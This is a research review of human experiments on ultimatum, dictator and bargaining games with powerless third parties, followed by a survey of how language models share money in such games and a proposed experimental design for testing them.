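The version in which X's rejection payoff was zero gives the best evidence of ill will towards Z. X received nothing whatever Y decided and never learned the decision, so refusing cost Y and Z money without punishing X or sending a message. Responders still refused significantly more often than when X would have gained $5 or $10 from a refusal. Some must have disliked seeing Z get more than they did, or wanted to reject an insulting offer even though nobody would hear about it. But responders refused less often than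 in the corresponding game in which X would have kept the money, so they seem to have resented the person who made the low offer more than the person who benefited from it.

### When the third party is a charity

In *The Role of Morals in Three-Player Ultimatum Games*, Casal, Fallucchi and Quercia (2018) found responders willing to use their veto to help. The experimenters replaced Z with the medical charity Doctors Without Borders and gave it a starting donation of €5. X started with €9 and could take any whole number of euros from the donation. X then offered Y either €1 or €5. If Y refused, X and Y received nothing.

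In one version, the charity kept only what X had left it, whether or not Y accepted. In another, a refusal restored the full €5. For example, if X took all €5 and offered Y €5, X would keep €9 if Y accepted. In the second version, Y could refuse, giving up €5 to return €5 to the charity. Concern for the charity's income therefore gives Y a reason to refuse only in the second version. X and Y lose the same amounts from a refusal in both.

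Some responders among the 174 participants at the University of Siena knew how much X had taken from the charity, and others did not. Those who knew refused more often the more X had taken. This alone doesn't show that they cared about the charity, because taking more from it also made X richer. But they refused even more often when a refusal restored the donation. The difference is evidence that some people wanted to compensate the charity, beyond any wish to punish X.

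In a second experiment, Casal and colleagues further separated the motives for refusing. The two most common were to compensate the charity and to reduce the gap between X and Y. Fewer people refused in order to punish X for being unkind to the charity, or because they thought accepting such a deal was wrong whatever the consequences.

This differs from the American experiments, in which a larger payment to Z did not consistently increase refusals. Several things could explain the difference. The charity helps people in medical emergencies, while Z was another participant who had drawn a weaker role. X also took money that the experimenters had already set aside for the charity, and people generally consider taking worse than failing to give. A refusal also undid the harm X had done, whereas the prize for Z was unrelated to anything X had taken. Casal and colleagues did not run their game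 with another student in the charity's place, so we don't know whether responders would make the same sacrifice for an ordinary person whose money X had taken.

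## Sharing when the recipient has no power at all

In the three-person game, X needs Y's consent, and every point X gives Y is a point that Z does not get. Z's small share could mean that people care little about anyone who cannot refuse, or only that giving points to Y was more useful. Games in which nobody can refuse help separate these explanations, because the person dividing the money doesn't need anyone's consent.

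### Helping the poorest person for free

In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel asked students in introductory economics courses in Berlin to choose between three ways of dividing money among three people. Every student chose as if they were the decider. The experimenters then formed groups of three, drew the roles at random and paid each group according to its decider's choice alone. In most versions, the decider received the same amount under all three divisions, so helping someone else cost them nothing.

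The table shows four versions, each with 30 students. The amounts are in German marks, each worth about half a US dollar at the time, and appear in the order decider, second person, third person. The remaining students chose a division in between.

| Best for the third person | Worst for the third person | Chose the best | Chose the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 17, 9) | (10, 19, 1) | 87% | 7% |
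| (12, 13, 5) | (12, 21, 3) | 43% | 40% |
| (12, 5, 4) | (12, 11, 2) | 53% | 27% |
| (7, 16, 5) | (9, 10, 1) | 77% | 10% |

In the first row, the third person could gain 8 marks while the second lost 2, and nearly all the students chose that division. In the second row, the third person could gain 2 marks while the second lost 8, and the students split almost evenly. In the third row, the decider was the richest of the three, and about half of the students helped the poorest person, although the second person lost three marks for every mark the poorest gained.

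Only the last row required a sacrifice from the decider. Most students gave up 2 of their 9 marks, which brought the poorest person 4 marks and the second person 6. In another version, doing the same for the others cost the decider only 1 mark, and 60% did so. Engelmann and Strobel attribute the lower percentage to chance. Since these sacrifices also raised the total, they do not show whether the students wanted to help the poorest person or to maximize the total.

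To separate the motives, Engelmann and Strobel pooled the choices and estimated how each feature of a division affected the odds of a student choosing it. An extra mark for whoever had the least raised the odds by 49%, while an extra mark in total raised them by 11% or 23%, depending on what else the model included. Fehr and Schmidt's measure of inequality explained nothing further, and seemed to matter a great deal only when they left the smallest payoff out of the model, so its apparent effect came from concern for the poorest person.

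Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that the strong interest in the total arose because the participants were economics students. If that is right, the second and third rows understate how often other people would help the poorest person.

Most of the students in Tilburg also studied economics. The Berlin students were only a few weeks into their courses, but nearly all of them helped a powerless person when it cost them nothing and cost the second person little. Complete indifference to Z therefore probably does not explain what most proposers did in Tilburg, where any extra points for Z had to come from X or Y.

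The Berlin students did not know their roles when they chose, and the chance of ending up poorest may have made them more concerned for the poorest person. Engelmann and Strobel found no sign of this when they repeated two of the games with students who knew their roles in advance. The number who chose the division with the highest total fell by a sixth, which could easily be chance.

Charness and Rabin also tested how far people would lower one person's payment to raise another's. In Barcelona, deciders chose what two other people would receive, without knowing their own fixed payment. When they could give both people 400, or give one 750 and the other 375, 54% of 24 deciders chose the unequal division. Only 18% of 22 deciders would leave one person with nothing so that the other received 1,200 instead of 400, although this division had the higher total.

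### When helping costs the decider money

Charness and Rabin also ran two-player games in which one player decided and the other, like Z, had no power. The deciders chose between two divisions, and the next table shows how many chose the one better for the recipient. A hundred units were worth about 70 US cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley.

| Decider gives up | Recipient gains | Position afterwards | Chose to help |
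|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | Recipient ahead | 69% |
| 25 | 350 | Recipient ahead | 48% and 50% |
| 100 | 400 | Equal | 73% |
| 100 | 400 | Recipient ahead | 33% |
| 400 | 400 | Equal | 22% |

Two sessions, one in each city, used the second choice. The third and fourth choices involved the same sacrifice and the same gain, but far more people helped when the recipient would only catch up with them.

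The last row is closest to the three-person game, where giving Z an extra point leaves someone else with one fewer. Only seven of 32 deciders shared equally, although no one with a veto was competing for the money. The deciders could give only half or nothing, and some would probably have given less than half if they could. In dictator games that allow any amount, people typically give a single recipient 20 to 30% of the money.

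Z's share in Tilburg was far below 20%. The high price of helping can therefore explain why X did not share equally with Z, but probably not why Z got so little. Y's presence seems to have reduced Z's share further, either because Y took the money X was willing to give away or because paying Y made X feel generous enough. This comparison is rough, since a dictator with one recipient doesn't have to split what they give. A better comparison would let X share the same 120 points with two people who both lacked a veto.

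### When two people share the decision

Y might also weaken X's sense of responsibility. Charness and Rabin had suggested this without testing it, and Dana, Weber and Kuang provided some evidence in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). In their basic game, a dictator chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient, or $5 for each. About 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, two dictators chose at the same time. If both made the selfish choice, they received $6 each and the passive third person received $1. If either chose equality, all three received $5. Only 35% of these dictators chose equality.

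Either dictator could guarantee the third person $5 without the other's help, which is much better protection than Y's veto. But the third person was worse off with two dictators than with one. If 65% of dictators choose selfishly and independently, both do so in about 42% of pairs, whereas 26% of single dictators chose selfishly.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), some people want to be selfish but make the fair choice to avoid condemnation. When the selfish result needs two people, nobody can single out either of them for blame. Y's consent may protect X from blame in a similar way.

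Some dictators may also have chosen the selfish option in the second version to protect the other dictator's earnings. Equality now cost the other dictator a dollar as well, so the third person's gain of $4 required a combined loss of $2 instead of $1. A test that kept this cost constant would show the effect of shared responsibility more clearly. Each version also had only about 20 dictators.

### When a little power is worse than none

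The recipient's power can also vary by degree. In Suleiman's (1996) *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, X offers Y a division, and if Y refuses, each player receives only a fraction δ (delta) of their proposed share. When δ is 0, both get nothing after a refusal, as in the ultimatum game. When δ is 1, a refusal changes nothing, so X is a dictator.

Suppose X keeps 80 out of 100 points and offers Y 20. With δ = 0.5, a refusal leaves X with 40 and Y with 10, so Y gives up 10 points to make X lose 40. With δ = 0, both are left with nothing, so Y gives up 20 to make X lose 80. Y therefore always gives up one point for every four X loses, but a higher δ limits how much Y can make X lose.

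A selfish proposer can afford to be greedier as δ rises. If Y is equally likely to accept or refuse the offer of 20, X earns on average

80 × (0.5 + 0.5δ) = 40 + 40δ.

If Y always accepts an equal split, X earns 50 from proposing one. The greedy offer is better for X when δ is above 0.25, if Y's chance of accepting stays the same.

Suleiman found that changing δ systematically affected the behaviour and beliefs of both proposers and recipients. It should make no difference if both players are selfish, because Y then accepts any positive offer at every δ below 1. In *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2017) summarise the research as showing that offers generally rise as δ falls, which they attribute mainly to proposers' fear of the consequences of offering too little.

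Two of the fairness models do not predict the recipients' gradual response to changes in δ. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, multiplying everyone's money by δ also multiplies Y's utility by δ, so Y should refuse the same offers, those with negative utility, at every δ below 1. In ERC, whenever δ is above 0, a refusal leaves Y with less money but the same share of the total, so Y should refuse only when δ is 0.

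In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) found that proposers lowered their offers as the balance of power moved in their favour, but raised them again when the recipient had no power at all. A powerless recipient could thus do better than one with a little power. The researchers traced the increase to a change in how proposers saw the situation, as they felt socially responsible for a recipient who could do nothing.

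Recipients did not expect this. They preferred more power to less and thought it would bring them more money, especially when the alternative was having no power. A recipient who could choose might therefore insist on a weak veto that would leave them worse off.

These results are consistent with the neglect of Z in the three-person game. Someone without a veto can get more than a person with a weak one, as Handgraaf and colleagues found, and still get less than a person with a full veto, as Z did compared with Y. The experiments in *Power gained, power lost* (2008) fit this ordering, since people demanded much more for themselves when they moved from the ultimatum game to the dictator game.

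Y's presence also means that X still has to bargain. In the two-person game, X has nothing left to bargain about once the recipient loses all power, and this may turn X's attention to responsibility. In the three-person game, X may never start to think of Z as someone in their care, especially if Y's consent makes the decision feel shared. Researchers could test this by varying Y's δ and checking whether X gives Z more once Y is powerless too.

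Proposers can also have reasons to be generous that make the recipient's power less important. Van Dijk and colleagues gave one person a choice between dividing 20 chips themselves and letting someone else divide 60. In some versions, the first person could then refuse the division, which either halved both payments or reduced them to nothing. People were much more willing to let the other person divide the chips if they could refuse afterwards. But those who divided the 60 chips were generally fair and seemed largely unaffected by the threat of refusal. They may have been returning a favour, since the first person had trusted them to divide the chips. Z never gets a chance to do X a favour like this.

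In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) examined whether power changes how much people care about others in general. Pairs of students in Zurich bargained online over who would do 300 simple additions. If the responder refused the proposed split, the work doubled, and the division of the extra work favoured the proposer, the responder or neither, depending on the version. In the version with a weak responder, for example, a proposer might offer to do 30 additions and leave 270 for the responder. If the responder refused, the proposer would do 270 and the responder 330.

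Offers and acceptance rates changed with the balance of power, but the amounts participants donated to the Red Cross did not. Bargainers can therefore treat a weaker opponent worse without becoming less generous to outsiders, so it is risky to infer from a low offer that someone does not care about others. Only 98 pairs, split between three versions, finished the experiment, so it could have missed a moderate change in donations. We can also learn little from it about complete powerlessness, because even the weak responder could cause the proposer a lot of extra work.

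### Asking without being able to refuse

Güth and Kocher prefer the impunity game to the dictator game. In the impunity game, recipients can protest by turning down their own share. The review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* reports that people refuse unfair offers least often in this game and most often in the ultimatum game. They seem reluctant to give up money in protest when the proposer loses nothing.

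A message sent before the decision can affect how much the recipient gets. In *Voice matters in a dictator game* (2008), Yamamori, Kato and colleagues let the recipient request a share before the dictator divided the money. Dictators gave more as the request rose to half of the money, but less as it rose beyond half.

A selfish dictator would ignore any request, because the recipient has no way to enforce it. The increase must therefore come from goodwill or from discomfort at refusing a direct request. Giving falls when the recipient asks for more than half, which suggests that a request works only while the dictator considers it reasonable. For Z, a reasonable request would presumably be closer to a third.

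*The power of asking* (Andreoni and Rao, 2011) varied which of two people could speak when one had $10 to divide. The person dividing the money gave more whenever the recipient could speak, and gave least when only the divider could speak. An explanation or apology may have substituted for money. If so, making X explain the division to Z without letting Z reply could leave Z worse off.

In another version, Andreoni and Rao encouraged the people dividing the money to imagine themselves as the recipient. Those people gave about as much to a silent recipient as others gave to one who asked. This gives some support to the idea that the newspaper readers and the students in Goerg and colleagues' games were kinder to Z because they had to think about more than one role. But uncertainty about roles made little difference in the Berlin results, so this explanation calls for caution. Knowing that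 one might become the poorest person may have less effect than deliberately imagining it.

In both experiments on requests, the recipient was the only other player. With three players, the proposer would have to weigh Z's request against the risk of Y's veto. A proposer who had already set aside money for Y might feel less able to grant Z's request, but if Y could also read the request, Y might be more willing to veto an offer that treated Z badly.

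### A vote that nobody needs

People can also lack influence even when they have a vote. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, studied three-person groups that divided money by majority vote. A proposer needed only one other vote and could leave the third person out. Unlike Z, that person had a vote, but it could not change the outcome once the other two agreed.

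Their theoretical example shows how little a vote can be worth. Alice, Bob and Carol have a dollar to divide and up to three rounds in which to agree. Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third. Suppose that they receive 20, 30 and 40 cents respectively if all three proposals fail. Selfish players can work backwards from the last round:

- In round three, Carol needs one vote besides her own. Alice's is the cheapest, so Carol offers her 20 cents, keeps 80 and gives Bob nothing.
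- In round two, Alice therefore expects 20 cents if Bob's proposal fails. Bob offers her that amount, keeps 80 cents and gives Carol nothing.
- In round one, Carol expects nothing if Alice's proposal fails. Alice can therefore keep the whole dollar with Carol's support.

Carol gets nothing, even though she has a vote, makes the last proposal and receives the largest payment if the group fails to agree. Her strength in the last round gives Bob a reason to exclude her in the second round, which leaves her with nothing to bargain with in the first.

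Real players excluded people too, though they did not reason this far. The table shows proposals that students at the California Institute of Technology made after gaining experience. A person counts as excluded if they would receive less than 5% of the money. The last two columns cover proposals that excluded one person and offered money to the partner who was weaker in theory.

| Maximum number of rounds | Proposals that excluded one person | Proposer's average share | Equal split between the two partners |
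|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 77% | 9% |
| Two | About the same | 69% | 7% |
| Three | 77% | Just over 50% | 62% |

The three-round figures come from games in which theory clearly identifies a weaker partner. As the games became harder to analyse, proposers became much fairer to their partners, but most still left the third person with almost nothing. All the other proposals in the three-round games gave something to everyone, and two thirds of these split the money equally among all three people, so equal splits made up only about 15% of all proposals in those games.

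Agranov and colleagues think proposers became fairer partly because they no longer knew who would accept a poor offer. An equal split with a partner was a safer way to get a second vote. The excluded person did not benefit from this uncertainty, because the proposer did not need a third vote. At the University of California, Irvine, where students were also less able to identify the weak partner, 68% of proposals in one-round games and 74% in two-round games still excluded someone.

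Having a good alternative to an agreement can even make a player more likely to be excluded. Agranov and colleagues cite a study by Miller, Montero and Vanberg in which proposers more often excluded the player who would receive more if the group failed to agree. That player had to be offered more to vote yes. As with the recipients who had a little power, a stronger position can hurt someone if it raises the share they would accept without making their consent necessary.

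The chosen partner could have voted against a proposal that excluded someone, much as Y can refuse on Z's behalf. Agranov and colleagues found no sign that inequality affected people's votes beyond its effect on their own share in the one- and two-round games at the California Institute of Technology, but it did in the three-round games. Okada and Riedl's responders also did not punish proposers for excluding the other responder.

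## What language models give to those who cannot refuse

Researchers have often given the two-person games to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and AI agents. But there appears to be no published experiment in which the models played the three-person ultimatum game, or a similar game where one recipient has a veto and another is powerless. Experiments with more parties cover other situations. In some, the model can punish someone for treating a passive person unfairly. In others, it divides goods as an outside planner. In Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), models vote as representatives of groups.

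### Generous dictators and undemanding responders

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, collected 100 answers from each of four models in each role. As dictators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave more than people had in an earlier study, and GPT-4o gave $50 out of $100 every time. As responders, all the models except DeepSeek-V3 would accept less than people would. GPT-4o set its minimum at $1 in all 100 runs.

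In Fehr and Schmidt's model, no player would both share equally as a dictator and accept $1 while the proposer keeps $99. Sharing equally requires a β of at least 0.5, accepting the $1 requires an α of about 0.01 or less, and the model assumes that β is never larger than α.

If GPT-4o played the same way with three players, the effect on Z would be hard to predict. A Y who accepts any offer does not protect Z, but an X who knows this does not have to pay for Y's consent and could give that money to Z instead.

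Equal splits are common among other models too. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the dictator game. Most of the models usually split the money equally, and when they did not, they tended to give away more than half. People give about 28% on average. Small changes in wording sometimes had a large effect. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Several models also gave more when the prompt included the lengthy standing instructions that some companies use for their chatbots.

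These gifts cost the models nothing, since a model has no use for the money, while generosity cost the newspaper readers little because they had only a tiny chance of being paid.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, give less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, running each game 100 times per model. The table shows the average share that each model gave as a dictator.

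| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 50% | 42% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 49% | 28% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 41% | 32% |

The reasoning models still gave about as much as people do, or more, so "greed" is a strong word for these results. The two models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training, so the gap may not come from reasoning alone.

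Li and Shirado have better evidence on whether reasoning makes a model less generous. It comes from a public goods game, in which four players each decide whether to contribute to a project that benefits them all. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. But one of the sequences it produced ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not told it to be selfish. The extra steps may have reduced giving by introducing that goal, and a model that planned around a different goal might not have given less.

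How much DeepSeek-R1 gives seems to depend partly on the instructions. It gave 28% in Li and Shirado's dictator game but almost always gave nothing in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* by Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026). The second study took its instructions from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues, who had worded them to encourage low offers. The currency and the amounts also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Neither result alone is enough to predict what DeepSeek-R1 would give Z.

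### Whether a veto raises the offer

Polachek and colleagues gave ten models both the dictator game and the ultimatum game in nearly identical words. They ran each combination of game, stake and starting wealth 150 times per model. Only five models offered more when the recipient could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more to a recipient who could not refuse.

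Polachek and colleagues conclude that the second group failed to distinguish the two games. They may be right, but a model that had learned to treat helpless people more kindly would produce the same numbers. Asking each model afterwards who could block the division would help separate the two explanations.

A proposer that responds to Y's veto has a reason to move money from Z to Y, as the human proposers in Tilburg did, while one that overlooks the veto might treat Y and Z alike. So models that understand bargaining better could leave Z with less.

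Models also differ in how much they offer a responder who can refuse. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either divided the money between itself and the responder or advised a person on what to propose, depending on the prompt. The last column shows how advising a person changed the offer, with the size of the sum and the type of responder held constant.

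| Model | Average offer | Change when advising a person, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | −10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller 32B version) | 33% | −13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −72 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | +1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −5 |

The changes for Gemma and Mistral are too small to distinguish from zero, but the change for Llama 3.3 is large. With $10 to divide and another AI as the responder, Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates that Llama 3.3 offers about 92% of the money when it plays for itself and 20% when it advises a person.

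An AI agent that bargains for a user is closer to the adviser's position, because its generosity costs the user money. The dictator results for models playing on their own behalf may therefore overstate what such an agent would give to Z. But the size of the drop varies too much between models for a general correction.

### When the other player can no longer retaliate

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, close to what people offer, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

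Some of the games resemble Z's situation in that a player can be exploited and have no way to respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. When they play ten rounds, a player can retaliate after being exploited in any round except the last.

Affonso measured cooperation round by round in games of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation seems to have depended much more on the other player's power to retaliate than Claude Opus 4.6's did. If the same difference carried over to dividing money, Z would fare worse with Gemini 3 Pro than with Claude Opus 4.6.

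That assumption is quite uncertain, because the other player in these games makes choices throughout and has usually earned some goodwill by round ten, whereas Z does nothing. The most advanced models also played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their percentages are less precise than those of the smaller models.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Across ten cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size accounts for part of OpenAI's decline, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. A company that tested how its agent treats powerless people would have to repeat the test after every upgrade.

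### Punishing someone for harming a passive person

Li and Shirado also ran a game with a passive third party. The model and two other participants, B and C, each start with 100 points. B takes points from C, which leaves B with 130 and C with 50. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. C makes no decisions and gets nothing back if the model punishes B.

GPT-4o paid to punish B in 98 of 100 runs, and o1 did so in 59. The rates were 100% and 81% for the two Gemini models, 95% for DeepSeek-V3 and 100% for DeepSeek-R1. In a similar game where GPT-4o was the victim, it punished the other player in only 13 runs. The comparison is imperfect because the other player in the second game had failed to return a favour instead of taking something.

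Other experiments suggest that models will punish on someone else's behalf. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) let models pay to wipe out the earnings of a person who had divided $30 unfairly, and several of them punished at rates similar to people's. *Outraged AI* (2025) uses the same kind of game, again with the model as an observer who has lost nothing.

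A model that punishes in these games might still accept a proposal that neglects Z if it were in Y's position, because refusing removes far fewer points from the proposer for each point given up. In Li and Shirado's game, each point the model gives up removes 5 from B. If Y refuses (65, 50, 5), Y gives up 50 points to remove 65 from X, or about 1.3 for each point. Refusing also takes Z's last 5 points, whereas the victim in the punishment games keeps what they have. Researchers could make the games more alike by requiring the model to give up more for each point it removes and by having punishment take C's remaining points too.

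### Dividing goods among several people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested models that had no stake in the outcome. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently, and compared the models' answers with those of people who had solved the same problems.

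One of their examples has two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. A planner can choose between different ideas of fairness:

| Aim | First person's value | Second person's value |
|---|---|---|
| Make the two equal | 35 | 35 |
| Help whoever has least | 45 | 65 |
| Maximise the total | 80 | 40 |

The equal division leaves one good unused, so it makes both people worse off than they need to be. People still often chose to minimise inequality in problems like these. The models rarely did, unless the same division was also attractive for another reason. They more often looked for divisions in which nobody would prefer another person's goods to their own. When the instructions did not ask for fairness, they tended to maximise the total.

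In the 120-point game, that last tendency would do nothing for Z, because every accepted proposal has the same total.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom produced an equal division themselves, but they consistently picked the most equal one when they chose from a list. They may have struggled to work out an equal division of the goods, which is a complicated search problem. Dividing 120 points equally is simple arithmetic, so the models' poor record with goods does not show that they would fail to propose (40, 40, 40).

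Giving a model a share in the outcome also changed its answers, while people answered much the same with or without one. X has a share, so results for neutral planners may not apply to X.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports how models played Charness and Rabin's two-person dictator games. For an easier test of concern for a third person, researchers could add Charness and Rabin's three-person game, in which the chooser picks between equal payments and slightly more for themselves. Nobody in that game has a veto, so the result would show how a model treats two powerless people when there is no bargaining.

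### Changing generosity inside a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B when it plays the dictator game. The model gave 46% on average with a neutral prompt, 49% when the prompt described it as a generous decision maker, and 22% when "selfish" replaced "generous".

The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the last two prompts. They used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into features that are easier to interpret. They selected the 2,048 features most connected with the difference and tested whether changing them would change the model's choices.

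In one test, the researchers kept the "generous" prompt but replaced the values of some features with those recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Giving fell by 10 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts, when they replaced features that are more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning. It fell by only 1 point when they replaced features more active in tasks that call for quick associations.

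They also built an adjustment from the feature differences and added it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. Adding it in the "generous" direction moved gifts towards an equal split, and reversing it moved them towards zero. The same adjustment raised or lowered the model's offers in the ultimatum game, and the lowest offer it would accept moved in the same direction. The adjustment barely changed the answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it was not just raising or lowering every number the model produced.

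These results suggest that how much the model gives to people with and without a veto depends partly on the same internal features. They do not show how it would divide a gift between a person with a veto and a person without one. A "generous" adjustment could raise both y and z, or it could raise y alone if the model treats Y as the only other player. Applying the same adjustment in the three-person game would show which happens.

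Most of the features that promote words such as "equal" and "split" were in the reasoning group. This seems at odds with Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning makes models less generous. But self-interested features appeared in both groups, and a feature that is active during arithmetic problems does not necessarily get stronger when a model thinks for longer. Zhang and colleagues also studied only one small model.

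### Why sharing with one person does not mean sharing with two

A model that always gives half to a single recipient could be following any of several rules. It might divide money equally among everyone affected, divide it equally with whoever it is dealing with, or have learned that 50 is the usual answer to this kind of question. With three players, the first rule leads to (40, 40, 40) and the second to something like (60, 55, 5).

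People do not treat the two situations alike. Proposers in Tilburg gave Z far less than dictators usually give a lone recipient.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game and estimated an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542 for Fehr and Schmidt's function. This β is above the 1/2 needed to share with one recipient but below the 2/3 needed to share with Z when there is also a responder.

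With one recipient, if X is ahead, each extra point X keeps lowers X's utility by 2 × 0.542 − 1 = 0.084, so X shares equally. With two recipients, if X is ahead of both, each extra point X keeps raises X's utility by 1 − 1.5 × 0.542 = 0.187, so X keeps as much as Y will allow.

If Y has the same α and β, X can keep at most 90 points in the 120-point game. Y would accept either (90, 25, 5) or (90, 20, 10), and X would be indifferent between them. A proposer that would give a lone recipient 60 points would therefore give Z at most 10.

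This prediction is inferred from a two-person game, and the estimates behind it are uncertain. Corazzini and colleagues derived β from Gemma's average offers in the ultimatum game, where the responder could refuse. Those offers averaged between 46% and 48% in the versions that gave the players male or female identities. A selfish proposer that feared refusal might offer just as much, so the true β could be far lower. It could also be higher, because even an equal split in a dictator game would show only that β is above 1/2. If β were 0.9, for example, X would want to share with Z too. The article does not give the formula that converts an average offer into a β of 0.542.

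The estimate of α has a different problem. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, but the sums ranged only from 2 to 10, and 1 is a large share of 3 or 4. Accepting 1 out of 10 would require an α of 0.125 or less. If Y accepted any positive amount in the 120-point game, an X with a β of 0.542 would propose (110, 5, 5). Z would still get almost nothing, but Y would get no more than Z.

### A direct test

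Researchers could test all this directly by giving models the 120-point game and varying only whether Z can refuse and whether Y sees z before deciding. Both changes need careful wording, because a prompt that mentions Z more often might increase Z's share simply by drawing attention to Z.

One solution is to have Z see the division and answer yes or no in every version. In half of them, a "no" from Z would leave all three players with nothing. In the other half, Z's answer would have no effect. Z could then object in both cases, and only the power to enforce the objection would differ. Y would also learn z in every version, either before or after deciding. This makes four versions with the same amounts and almost the same wording. A fifth, in which Z gives no answer, would match the original game in Tilburg.

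The next table gives invented averages for z and the most likely meaning of each pattern. The third column combines the two versions in which Z can refuse.

| Z powerless, Y sees z before deciding | Z powerless, Y sees z afterwards | Z can refuse | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | The model shares equally whatever power people have |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | Z gets more than the minimum only in return for consent |
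| 20 | 5 | 35 | The model gives to a powerless Z only when Y might object |
| 20 | 20 | 35 | The model gives something freely and more to avoid a refusal |
| 45 | 45 | 35 | The model favours people who cannot protect themselves |

The Tilburg proposers came closest to the third row, since they gave Z more when Y could see the full division. Half of the models in Polachek and colleagues' experiment gave more to recipients without a veto, so they might produce the last row. Equal amounts in every version could also mean that the model had not identified who could refuse, so the researchers should ask it afterwards which players could.

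The test should let the model write its own division instead of picking one from a list. Wang and colleagues found that offering a list of options significantly changed more than half of the results they compared in economic games. Repeating the test with 130 points, still in steps of 5, would also help, because the points could not be divided equally. The closest divisions would be (45, 45, 40), (45, 40, 45) and (40, 45, 45). If a model always gave Z the smallest share, that would show a preference that (40, 40, 40) hides.

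Repeating the same prompt thousands of times would add little information. Araujo and Uhlig reduced their runs from 100 to 50 per combination because the answers varied so little, while Einwiller and colleagues found large differences between similar wordings. A better design would use, say, ten neutral wordings with 50 runs each and compare the versions within each wording.

Suppose a powerless Z gets 12 points more on average when Y sees z before deciding, and this difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across the ten wordings. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 5 to 19 points. Treating the 500 runs in each version as independent would make the result look much more precise than it is.

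Finally, the model should play the whole game once for itself and once for a user who keeps X's share. If Z gets less when the model plays for the user, the model was generous mainly when nobody lost anything by it.

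## What happens to people without a veto when agents bargain for others

In the laboratory, X has to decide how much Z matters. For an agent that bargains for a principal, that decision is already partly made, because its instructions specify whose payoff to raise.

Z has nothing to lose when X and Y agree, but an agreement between two companies can leave an outsider worse off than no agreement would.

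### Hiring someone else to decide

People may hire an agent partly because the agent will be less generous than they would be. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and often got close to nothing.

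An agent who hopes to be hired again has a reason to give little, and the principal can choose that agent without personally making a selfish division. Hamman and colleagues suggest that some people delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. The dictators who shared a decision in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment may have had a similar motive.

Although an AI agent does not need the work itself, the company that sells it needs customers. If users prefer agents that win them better terms, developers have a reason to build agents that leave little for anyone else.

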